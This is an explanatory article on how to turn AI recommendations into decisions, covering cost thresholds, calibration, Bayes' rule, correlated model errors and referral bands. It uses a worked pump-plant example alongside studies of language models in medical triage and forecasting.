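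The models differed much less in how well they ranked the cases. Given a randomly chosen emergency and a randomly chosen non-emergency, the chance that a model gave the emergency the higher probability was between 95% and 99%. Yamin and colleagues could not measure this for ChatGPT Health, so they used GPT-5-mini, the model the service reportedly ran on. Because GPT-5-mini also ranked the cases well, they attribute much of the service's poor result to an implicit preference for avoiding needless referrals.

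Whether that preference was wrong depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common emergencies are. Among the 576 cases, ChatGPT Health missed about 33 emergencies and made about 51 needless referrals. A model with the worst of the other models' figures, catching 94% of emergencies and needlessly referring 28% of other cases, would have missed about 4 and made about 143 needless referrals. That model does better if missing an emergency is more than about three times as bad as a needless referral, which most people would surely accept. But one in nine of these cases was an emergency. If only one in a hundred were, and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 39 times as bad. A service used mostly for minor complaints has some reason to be sparing with referrals, although that is no excuse for sending away a patient whose symptoms clearly point to an emergency.

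### Stating the costs

The researchers then stated the costs in the question, using seven ratios that ranged from a miss being a hundredth as bad as a false alarm to a hundred times as bad. In one version, they assigned a cost of 10 to a missed emergency and 1 to an unnecessary visit, and asked for the decision with the lowest expected cost.

When GPT-5-mini reasoned before answering, stating a ratio of five or ten raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. A change of priorities that lowers the probability required for a referral usually brings in more patients both with and without emergencies, so some of the improvement probably came from the model using the information it already had more consistently.

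Across the 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting, stating a ratio generally moved the recommendations in the right direction, but not always far enough. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded with reasoning off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 responded at every reasoning level, but too weakly, especially when the ratio was extreme. Giving the models the threshold probability instead of the costs produced similar results.

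When no costs were stated, the implied ratios ranged from moderately to strongly cautious and varied with both the model and its reasoning setting. A hospital that switched to a "faster" mode of the same model could therefore change how it trades missed emergencies against needless referrals without anyone deciding to.

Yamin and colleagues give two caveats about ChatGPT Health. First, a high threshold does not explain the whole shortfall. GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed the service to catch more emergencies at the same rate of false alarms, so it may not have been applying any single weighting of missed emergencies against false alarms. Second, nobody outside the company can reproduce the service, because the version in the original test is no longer available and its instructions and safeguards are unpublished.

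The form of the test may also have affected the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that the original test required a single letter from A to D and banned clarifying questions. In the first experiment, more natural conversation improved accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and the models triaged diabetic ketoacidosis correctly every time. In the second, which followed the original test more closely, free-text answers did slightly worse, and the best results came from natural descriptions with a forced choice of category. So format affected accuracy, but not in a consistent direction. Format also complicates the comparison between ChatGPT Health and the other models, because Yamin and colleagues asked those models for a yes or no, which is easier than choosing among four levels of urgency.

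### When the model can defer

The triage models could only answer yes or no. In their study of revealed preferences, Yamin and colleagues added a third option, letting models diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. The researchers tested GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and fitted three penalties for each model, for a false alarm, a miss and a deferral.

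The implied harm of deferring was often close to zero compared with that of a false alarm, because the models deferred almost every time in some of the tasks. The implied harm of a miss was more moderate. Judging from how much the ratios moved in the study's stability checks, a typical miss counted as perhaps twice as bad as a false alarm, though this is only a rough inference.

Ignoring the cost of deferral can lead an organisation to spend more on checks than they save. At the pump plant, a specialist check costs £10,000, a quarter of the loss from a needless shutdown. An adviser that ignored this cost would send even the 860 unflagged pumps to the specialist. The plant would spend £8.6 million on checks to find five faults that would have cost it £1.8 million.

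The models' tendency to defer is partly understandable, because the basic question asked whether they could "make a decision" about the patient and didn't mention the consequences of deferring. Adding a probability to the question made the models defer less and raised the implied penalty for deferring, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate and so contained no new information about the patient. A fitted ratio therefore applies to a particular model and wording of the question, and may not hold for a different wording.

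The costs a model reports for errors are not a reliable guide to its decisions. When asked for the relative costs of the three errors, every model gave a higher ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost than its decisions implied. Combined with the model's own probabilities, the costs it reported for a task in general matched only 24–58% of its decisions, depending on the model, while costs fitted to its decisions matched 61–82%. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on the diabetes cases, the reported costs matched 0% of decisions and the fitted costs matched 98.6%.

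The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers fitted the costs to those same decisions and asked the models what the costs *should* be. A model could answer that question sensibly without describing its own behaviour. But a user who wants to know what a recommendation assumes would probably ask something similar, and would get a misleading answer.

Stating the costs worked less reliably here than in the triage study. The implied ratios usually moved towards the stated ones, but some overshot and others moved the wrong way. GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Supplying an accurate probability also made the models more reluctant to defer. The researchers simulated how much losses would fall if the probability corrected only the models' risk estimates, and their predictions had a weak negative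 correlation with the actual changes (−0.26). When they allowed for the greater reluctance to defer, the correlation rose to 0.75.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a third, even more discouraging result in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They let models answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining scored 0. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The researchers stated the penalty in the question and varied it from 0.1 to 100, but the models kept answering almost everything, including questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test on which they were often wrong. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

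In the diagnosis study, models often deferred in almost every case, while in this one they rarely abstained. Neither pattern seems to have depended much on the cost of deferring. GPT-5-mini followed stated costs in triage when it was reasoning, but barely responded to penalties here. Wang and colleagues suggest that models tend strongly to give an answer. That would fit both findings, because "go to hospital" and "stay at home" are both answers, whereas abstaining is not.

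Wang and colleagues also tried making the decision outside the model. They compared its stated confidence with λ/(1 + λ) and abstained on its behalf if the confidence was lower. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved, but every one still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The scores stayed negative because the models' stated confidence was too high, even though the threshold was right for the penalties.

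### Models that contradict their own probabilities

A fitted cost ratio is informative only if a model's decisions roughly follow from its probabilities. In the triage study they mostly did. Generally, 80–100% of a model's decisions were consistent with its own probabilities and a single cost ratio. Smaller models can be much less consistent. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six of them, three from the Gemma 4 family and three from Qwen3.5, the largest with about 12 billion parameters. Organisations use models of this size when data must stay on their own premises or when each query must be cheap.

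The researchers wrote 200 cases from 20 public datasets, on subjects ranging from loan defaults to machine failures. In one, a student has passed none of their first-year courses, unnecessary academic support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Support is worthwhile if the chance of dropping out is at least 9%. Each model had to give a probability and a decision together. When a model answered without working through the problem first, between a quarter and a half of its decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer, compared with half for decisions made by coin toss.

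The researchers first asked the models for each probability with no decision attached. When they included costs in the question, the models' direct estimates also shifted, by the equivalent of 16 to 24 percentage points beyond ordinary random variation. The evidence was identical, and a high cost for missing a fault is no reason to think the pump is more likely to be faulty.

In another part of the study, half of the questions left out one or both costs. For example, the student's case might mention that the intervention takes about 45 minutes instead of giving the cost of unnecessary support. Such a question doesn't contain enough information for a decision, so the right response is to identify what is missing. When answering directly, the models correctly said which costs were missing, or that none were, on only 11–43% of the questions. A model that always replied "enough information" would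 have scored 50%.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour, fixed much of this. The examples paired each model's own earlier probability with the decision that followed from it, so they taught consistency without teaching the models anything about loans or machines.

| | Before training, answering directly | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that contradict the stated probability | 25–50% | Under 2% for the three strongest models, when they reasoned step by step and the costs came in a familiar form |
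| Shift in probability when costs appear | 16–24 points | 2–12 points |
| Correctly identifying which costs, if any, are missing | 11–43% | 85–99.7% |

Some of the first improvement came from reasoning alone, since those three models contradicted themselves only 5–8% of the time when they worked through the problem without training. The trained models did well on new subjects but less well on new ways of presenting the costs, such as a bet or an insurance premium. Models trained to answer directly still contradicted themselves in 16–43% of decisions when training had left out a whole type of presentation.

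Training one model both to spot missing costs and to decide made its decisions worse, so the researchers had one model check whether the costs were complete and a second decide the cases that passed. For five of the six models, the two steps together gave the right result on 88–99% of questions. The study did not test frontier models, which may need this fix less. It also measured only consistency, and a consistent model can still act on an inaccurate probability.

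### Getting a recommendation with known values

An engineer who can question the system directly can avoid most of these problems by separating the questions.

1. **Ask for the probability first.** The question should describe the pump's readings and ask how likely a fault is, without mentioning a shutdown or any costs. Asking several times in fresh conversations and averaging the answers removes some of the random variation.
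2. **State the costs in a new conversation.** The engineer gives the loss from a missed fault, the loss from a needless shutdown and the price of a specialist check, then asks the model to compare the options step by step before recommending one. Omitting the price of the check invites the model to treat it as free.
3. **Repeat with the costs changed.** Suppose the model put the chance of a fault at 32% and recommended a shutdown over leaving the pump on. Given the £60,000 loss at the plant with a standby pump, it should now prefer to keep the pump running, because the threshold probability rises from 10% to 40%. If it doesn't, the stated costs are not driving the recommendation. Leaving out a cost altogether is another useful test, since the model should ask for it.
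4. **If the answers conflict, make the comparison outside the model.** The engineer can apply the plant's own threshold to the stated probability, provided the probabilities are reliable. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from a sample of past cases with known outcomes. This can compensate for a model whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low, as long as it still ranks the cases well.

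Many systems give only the recommendation, so the engineer has to treat the values behind it as unknown, although even a rough idea of them helps. Suppose a system's probabilities are sound but it weights both errors equally, so it recommends shutting down only above 50%. If a plant's threshold is 10%, that recommendation is more than enough reason to stop the pump. A recommendation to keep running is much less useful, because it covers every probability up to 50%, including many at which this plant should stop the pump.

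A system that instead treats a miss as fifty times as bad as a false alarm will recommend a shutdown once the probability of failure reaches about 2%. Engineers can rely on its "keep running" but should question its "shut down". An engineer who doesn't know which kind of system is giving the advice can't safely rely on either answer without the probability or a record of how often past recommendations proved right.

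## How likely the recommendation is to be wrong

The system in the pump example classifies 90% of pumps correctly, because it flags 90% of the faulty ones and leaves 90% of the sound ones alone. A flagged pump is only 32% likely to be faulty, though an engineer could easily take the accuracy figure to mean that it is 90% likely. The accuracy figure is an average over all 1,000 pumps, most of which are sound and correctly left alone, while the 140 flagged pumps include all the false alarms. As with Scania's trucks, a system that never raised an alarm would be even more accurate, at 95%.

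### From accuracy to the chance of a fault

Bayes' rule gives the probability the engineer needs. It divides the share of pumps that are both faulty and flagged by the share that are flagged at all. With the vertical bar read as "given that",

P(faulty | flagged) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%.

The same rule shows what the system's silence means:

P(faulty | not flagged) = (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.005 / 0.86 ≈ 0.6%.

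The calculation is quicker in odds. Before the system reports, the odds of a fault are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A flag is nine times as common among faulty pumps as among sound ones, so it multiplies the odds by nine, giving 9 to 19, or 32% again. This multiplier is called the *likelihood ratio*. When the system doesn't flag a pump, the likelihood ratio is one ninth.

The starting odds that a pump is faulty come from the *base rate*, the share of all pumps that are faulty, so the chance that the same system's recommendation is wrong depends on the base rate.

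| Faulty pumps | Chance of a fault if flagged | Chance of a fault if not flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

A vendor who tests the system on equal numbers of faulty and sound pumps can truthfully report that 90% of its alarms were correct. At a plant where 1% of pumps are faulty, only 8% of the alarms would be correct. Stopping a pump and running it have the same expected loss when the chance of a fault is 10%, so at 8% this plant should ignore the alarm unless it has other evidence.

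Overall guarantees can hide the same problem. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the true label in a chosen share of cases. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* that a system can meet a 90% target by covering 96% of the common class and under 1% of the rare one. They tested the method on 15 datasets, including one on truck failures. Setting a separate standard for each class raised coverage of the rare class by 62 percentage points on average. When the set contains both labels, their system sends the case to a human reviewer.

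### Checking a stated probability

Some systems give a probability for each case. To check how well calibrated these probabilities are, the analyst sorts past local cases into bands by the probability the system gave at the time, then compares the average probability in each band with the share of cases in which the predicted outcome occurred.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state the chance for each. An audit removed 13, mostly because someone had already solved them. The model then attempted the other 87.

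| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

On average, the model gave itself a 62% chance of solving a problem, but it solved only 10% of them. Its *expected calibration error* was 51 percentage points. This is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual success rate in each band, weighted by the number of problems in the band. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. The model scored 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying "50%" every time.

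The stated chances were still useful for ranking. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%), so a mathematician could sensibly use the ratings to choose which problems to try first. Conversely, a system that gave every pump at this plant a 5% chance of a fault would be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking, so an analyst needs to check both.

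### How well calibrated language models are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of eleven models, most from 2024 and 2025, found that the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%. The gap depends on how hard the question is, so subtracting nine points from every stated confidence would not correct it. In one test, models guessed a person's age at death and gave the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For guesses within one year, the models' stated chance averaged 34%, while the true chance, based on life tables, was 10%. For guesses within twenty years, the stated chance averaged 81% and the true chance was 92%. The models were overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one, a pattern psychologists have long found in people.

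Agents also overestimate their chances of success before they begin a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict whether they would complete command-line tasks, and their average prediction exceeded their success rate by 13 to 41 percentage points.

Newer models can be much better calibrated. Most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by as much as 29 points, when telling AI-generated portraits from real ones, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models tested in July, was off by only 0.1 of a point. Yet a related model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, was off by 51 points on the mathematical conjectures. Good calibration on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another, which is the main reason for an organisation to test a system on its own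 cases.

### How many cases a rare error needs

Khaitan and colleagues calculate that nine successes in 87 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5.5% to 18.5%. The uncertainty is greater within individual bands. In the 80–89% band, three successes in eight attempts could reflect a true rate as low as 14% or as high as 69%.

The precision of an estimated error rate depends mostly on the number of errors seen rather than the number of cases. Estimating a rare error rate to within half its value either way takes about 15 errors. Since 0.6% of unflagged pumps are faulty, the plant would have to inspect roughly 2,600 of them to find that many. It would have to pick them at random and open them up on purpose, since nobody normally dismantles a pump that seems fine. The 32% figure for flagged pumps is much easier to estimate. Getting it to within ten percentage points takes about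 84 flagged pumps, which the plant would have after monitoring 600 pumps.

A record with no errors is weaker evidence than it looks. If 3% of unflagged pumps were faulty, an inspection of 100 of them would still find no faults about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, *n* cases without an error rule out only error rates above about 3/*n*.

A rough estimate is often enough. Finding 5 faults among 860 unflagged pumps puts their fault rate between about 0.2% and 1.4%. The range is wide, but all of it is far below the 10% at which the engineer would stop a pump, so a more precise estimate would not change the decision to leave unflagged pumps running.

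### When conditions change

Figures can go out of date because the cases change or the system does. If the plant replaces its ageing pumps and only the base rate changes, the old flagging rates still hold, and the engineer can multiply the new starting odds by the old likelihood ratio.

That shortcut fails if the new cases are also harder to judge. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six leading models the same 41 questions about a set of financial documents, giving them either only the files containing the answer or the whole collection. Accuracy was 4 to 18 percentage points lower with the whole collection, depending on the model. The size of the drop is uncertain, because there were few questions and an audit found that some conclusions depended on how the answers were graded. Still, a buyer who tests a system on tidy files should expect worse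 results on untidy ones. According to Sánchez, the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence would not have helped a user spot the errors.

A new model version can be better or worse calibrated than the last. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the calibration error of Claude Opus was about 12 points in version 4.1, 14 in version 4.5 and 7 in version 4.6. Across all the models listed, it ranged from 7 to 34 points. A plant can check for such changes by keeping a few hundred past cases with known outcomes and testing each new version on them before relying on it. The cases must stay out of the developer's training data, or the new version may have learned the answers.

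### Combining the recommendation with one's own judgement

Engineers usually have evidence of their own. Suppose an engineer who listens to the pumps suspects a fault in 80% of faulty pumps and 20% of sound ones. The engineer's suspicion is four times as common among faulty pumps as among sound ones. If the engineer and the system make their mistakes independently, the likelihood ratios multiply. When the system flags a pump and the engineer also suspects it, the odds of a fault are 1/19 × 9 × 4, or 36 to 19, which is a 65% chance.

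Suppose instead that the engineer judges mostly by the vibration display, which uses the same sensor as the system. When a loose mounting makes a sound pump appear to shake, both wrongly judge it faulty. The engineer still suspects 80% of faulty pumps and 20% of sound ones overall, but now mostly misjudges the same pumps as the system. Of the 140 flagged pumps, the engineer suspects 40 of the 45 faulty ones and 76 of the 95 sound ones.

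| The engineer's view of a flagged pump | Faulty if errors are independent | Faulty if errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects a fault | 36 of 55 (65%) | 40 of 116 (34%) |
| Thinks it is sound | 9 of 85 (11%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

With shared errors, the engineer's agreement raises the chance of a fault only from 32% to 34%, and disagreement lowers it only to 21% instead of 11%.

At the first plant none of this affects the decision, since every figure in the table is above 10%. It does affect the decision at the plant with a standby pump, where stopping is worthwhile only above 40%. If that plant went by the flag alone, it would leave all 140 flagged pumps running and lose £2.7 million. With an engineer whose errors were independent, it would stop the 55 pumps the engineer suspected and lose £1.3 million. With an engineer whose errors were shared, it should still leave every pump running,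 so the second opinion would not reduce the loss. If it mistook the shared errors for independent ones and stopped the 116 pumps the engineer suspected, it would lose £3.34 million, more than if it had never asked the engineer.

Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*, and it is the subject of a theoretical model by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In the model, the person and the AI each average a set of clues from a common pool, and the overlap between them is

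λ = (clues that both have) / (clues that the AI has).

Seeing the AI's advice could never make a person's decisions worse if they allowed for the overlap correctly, but someone who ignores it counts the common clues twice. If λ is low, the advice still helps that person. At middling values, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse and advice from a strong one improves them. At high values, the best arrangement is for either the person or the AI to decide alone. The model also implies that an AI can improve on a benchmark without becoming more useful to an expert, if the expert already knew most of what it has learned.

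New evidence can be very valuable when the condition is rare. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand, with a doctor and an AI who each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and a second, independent flag from the other raises it to 83%.

The engineer should write down a judgement, and the evidence for it, before seeing the recommendation. Guo and colleagues assume the same order in their framework for measuring reliance. After some months, the plant can count how many pumps turned out to be faulty when both the engineer and the AI flagged a fault, and how many when only one did. Those counts already include any overlap between the two, so nobody has to assume that their judgements are independent.

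The overlap between people's errors and an AI's probably varies a great deal between tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and a model on questions about AI safety, compared with 0.60 between two different models. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right about 78% of the time, but nobody can do that in practice.

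### Asking several AI systems

A plant might instead seek a second opinion from another AI. If the errors were independent, this would work very well. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that when each adviser is right with probability *p*, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a majority that wins by *d* votes is right with probability

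1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*d*</sup>).

If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time and split 8–6, the majority is 84.5% likely to be right. If all 14 agree, they are practically certain to be right.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from more than 300 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote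 of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, that number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 when judging whether one sentence follows from another, so they were worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time, but would have been right 99.99% of the time if the models had been independent. Some of that gap may reflect debatable questions, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people and the sample deliberately included sentences on which they disagreed. Other studies may have a similar problem, since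 an error in the answer key makes all good models look wrong on the same question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in estimation questions. Removing the 5.5% of answers that looked suspect changed the models' average errors by only about 5%, so most of the shared error there was real.

#### When unanimity is a bad sign

Errors can also overlap more on bad cases than on good ones. Suppose the plant asks nine AI agents whether a pump is safe to keep running. On sound pumps, each agent answers yes 75% of the time, independently of the others. One fault in ten leaves no trace in the data, and in those cases all nine agents answer yes. On the remaining faulty pumps, each answers yes one time in six. Each agent is therefore right 75% of the time on both sound and faulty pumps.

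Out of 1,000 pumps, 950 are sound, and about 71 of these get nine "yes" votes while 214 get eight. Of the 50 faulty pumps, 5 get nine "yes" votes and practically none get eight. A vote of eight to one is therefore almost proof that the pump is sound. A unanimous vote, however, raises the chance of a fault from 5% to nearly 7%. Independent agents would usually cast at least one mistaken "no", so unanimity makes it more likely that something has fooled them all.

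Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, proved that this can happen under less extreme assumptions and measured how much real models' errors overlap. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to approve factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. For openly available models from different families, the correlation between their underlying tendencies to err averaged 0.58 on good proposals and 0.60 on bad ones, though the two figures were much further apart for some pairs. Asking the same model repeatedly gave a typical correlation of 1.00, so the extra votes added almost nothing.

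At a correlation of 0.6, their formula implies that a majority of agents who are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong in about 14% of cases, however many agents voted. A better voting rule can help more than a bigger committee. Li and Hai score a rule that needs *k* approvals by

(share of good proposals rejected) + κ × (share of bad proposals accepted),

where κ is the odds that a proposal is bad, multiplied by how much worse it is to accept a bad one than to reject a good one. If the proposal is to keep a pump running, κ is 1/19 × 9, or about 0.47. The higher κ is, the more approvals the best rule demands.

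Li and Hai chose *k* using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Simple majority had an average loss of 60.3 on their scale. Choosing *k* to suit the consequences of error, while assuming that errors were independent, reduced the loss to 52.5, and allowing for the measured correlations reduced it to 50.8. The last two methods gave different rules in 41% of cases, so correlation often changes the best rule, but here about four-fifths of the benefit came from taking the consequences into account. An organisation without enough data to estimate correlations can still get that part of the benefit if it knows the agents' error rates. Both halves came from the same benchmarks, so the tests do not show how well a chosen rule would work on other kinds of case.

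### When there is no track record

A new system has no local record, but the engineer can use a *reference class*, a group of similar cases with known outcomes. The plant's own maintenance logs give a base rate, and results from other plants with similar pumps give rough flagging rates. A vendor's own trial deserves less weight because it tends to favor the system. For an agent's stated confidence, the reference class might be other agents. If a new agent reports an 80% chance of success and is as overconfident as those in *Blind Spots*, its real chance is between 39% and 67%.

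Different classes will give different answers, and it is better to keep the range than to average it. Suppose the fault rate is between 2% and 10%, and the system catches 70–95% of faults and flags 5–20% of sound pumps. A flagged pump then has a 7% chance of being faulty under the least favourable figures and a 68% chance under the most favourable. At the first plant, a shutdown is the better choice across most, but not all, of that range.

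The engineer can then calculate how unreliable the system would have to be to change the choice. At a fault rate of 5%, a flag has to raise the odds of a fault from 1 in 19 to 1 in 9 to reach the 10% threshold, so it must be at least 2.1 times as common among faulty pumps as among sound ones. If the system catches 90% of faults, it could flag up to 43% of sound pumps, more than four times the rate in the example, and the engineer should still stop a flagged pump. If the flagging rates are right, the fault rate could fall to 1.2% without changing the choice.

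These questions are easier to answer than "How accurate is it?". Someone who has watched the system for a week may not know whether it flags 8% or 15% of sound pumps, but will have noticed if it flags nearly half of them.

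## The probabilities at which to accept, reject or refer

An engineer can calculate the probabilities at which the best choice changes just once, then compare each flagged pump's chance of a fault with them. This is easier than working out three expected losses for every pump, which an engineer would soon stop doing.

### One threshold for two options

Suppose that no specialist is available, so the engineer can only shut the pump down or keep it running. Let *p* be the chance that the pump is faulty, *C*<sub>FA</sub> the loss from a false alarm and *C*<sub>M</sub> the loss from a miss. Shutting down loses money only if the pump is sound, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FA</sub>. Running on loses money only if the pump is faulty, so its expected loss is *pC*<sub>M</sub>. Shutting down is at least as good when

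(1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FA</sub> ≤ *pC*<sub>M</sub>,

and solving for *p* gives the threshold probability:

*p* ≥ *C*<sub>FA</sub> / (*C*<sub>FA</sub> + *C*<sub>M</sub>).

With losses of £40,000 and £360,000, the threshold is 40/400, or 10%. A flagged pump, at 32%, is well above it, so shutting the pump down has a lower expected loss (£27,100) than running it (£115,700). For an unflagged pump, at 0.6%, the expected loss is about £2,100 from running it and about £39,800 from stopping it. Without a specialist, the engineer should therefore accept both of the system's recommendations.

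Doctors call this the therapeutic threshold, which the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described in 1975. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that the threshold varies between patients. It is lower for severely ill patients, because withholding treatment would harm them more, and it changes as a patient improves or deteriorates. A plant has the same reason to set a lower threshold for a pump that feeds a boiler than for one that drains a car park.

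*The threshold model revisited* defines the medical version with four utilities, for treated and untreated patients with and without the disease. The threshold depends only on two differences between these utilities, the harm treatment does to a person without the disease and the benefit it gives a person who has it. It equals harm / (harm + benefit). Anything a sick patient suffers whether treated or not cancels out.

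### Adding a check

Now suppose that the engineer can refer the pump to a specialist who never errs and answers at once, for a fee *C*<sub>R</sub>. Referring costs *C*<sub>R</sub> whether the pump is faulty or sound. It beats running on when *pC*<sub>M</sub> is more than *C*<sub>R</sub>, and it beats shutting down when (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FA</sub> is more than *C*<sub>R</sub>. Referral is therefore the best option when

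*C*<sub>R</sub>/*C*<sub>M</sub> < *p* < 1 − *C*<sub>R</sub>/*C*<sub>FA</sub>.

At £10,000 a check, this band runs from 2.8% to 75%. The engineer should leave a pump running if the probability is below 2.8%, shut it down if the probability is above 75%, and call the specialist otherwise. A flagged pump falls inside the band, so the engineer should refer the "shut down" recommendation rather than accept or reject it. An unflagged pump falls below the band, and checking it would cost £10,000 to avoid an expected loss of £2,100.

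Checking the 140 flagged pumps instead of stopping them all cuts the plant's total loss per 1,000 pumps from £5.6 million to £3.2 million. Unflagged faults account for £1.8 million of that £3.2 million.

Singh and colleagues calculate the highest price at which review is worthwhile by dividing the total loss that the reviews prevent by the number of cases reviewed. Here the checks prevent 95 needless shutdowns, which would have cost £3.8 million, so the plant could pay up to £27,100 for each of the 140 checks. A perfect check on a single pump is worth at most £36,000, and only when the chance of a fault is exactly 10%, because the engineer's expected loss without a check is greatest at that point. If specialists charged more than £36,000 per check, the referral band would disappear, leaving a single threshold between accepting and rejecting.

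A band of this kind first appeared in machine recognition of text. In 1957, Chow gave a character reader the option of withholding a classification. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate are related under the best possible rule, so that a designer can calculate the error rate directly from the rejection rates at different settings. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the case of two classes, where every error has a loss of 1 and withholding an answer has a loss of *c*. The machine should answer "no" when the probability of "yes" is below *c*, answer "yes" when it is above 1 − *c*, and withhold an answer in between. These are the pump's formulas with *C*<sub>FA</sub> and *C*<sub>M</sub> both equal to 1.

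The same paper points out that probabilities need to be accurate only near the thresholds. If *c* is 0.2, for example, a machine doesn't need to distinguish a probability of 88% from one of 96%, because both are above 80% and the answer is "yes" either way.

If the probabilities are inaccurate near the thresholds, Chow's rule is no longer the best available. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows this and proposes a separate threshold for each class, which gave better results on remote-sensing images. A more basic mistake is to use a symmetrical band when the two errors have different costs. A plant that priced both errors at £40,000 would check pumps with a fault probability between 25% and 75%. It would keep running a pump that had a 20% chance of a fault, at a true expected loss of £72,000.

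### When the reviewer can be wrong

Suppose now that the specialist is right only with probability *a*, whatever the state of the pump, and that the engineer acts on the finding. The expected loss from referring is then

*C*<sub>R</sub> + (1 − *a*)[*pC*<sub>M</sub> + (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FA</sub>].

The bracketed term is the average cost of a wrong finding. For a flagged pump it is £115,700 + £27,100, or about £142,900. Shutting down without a check has an expected loss of £27,100. Subtracting the specialist's fee from this leaves £17,100 to cover the specialist's mistakes. The check is worthwhile only if 1 − *a* is at most 17,100/142,900, or 12%, so the specialist must be right at least 88% of the time.

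A less reliable specialist also narrows the range of pumps worth referring.

| Specialist is right | Refer when the chance of a fault is between |
|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 2.8% and 75% |
| 95% | 3.5% and 50% |
| 90% | 4.3% and 36% |
| 80% | 6.1% and 21% |
| 70% | 8.3% and 13% |
| Less than about 64% | Never |

The top of the band falls much faster than the bottom rises, because when a pump is probably faulty, most of the specialist's mistakes are passing a faulty pump, and each of these mistakes costs £360,000.

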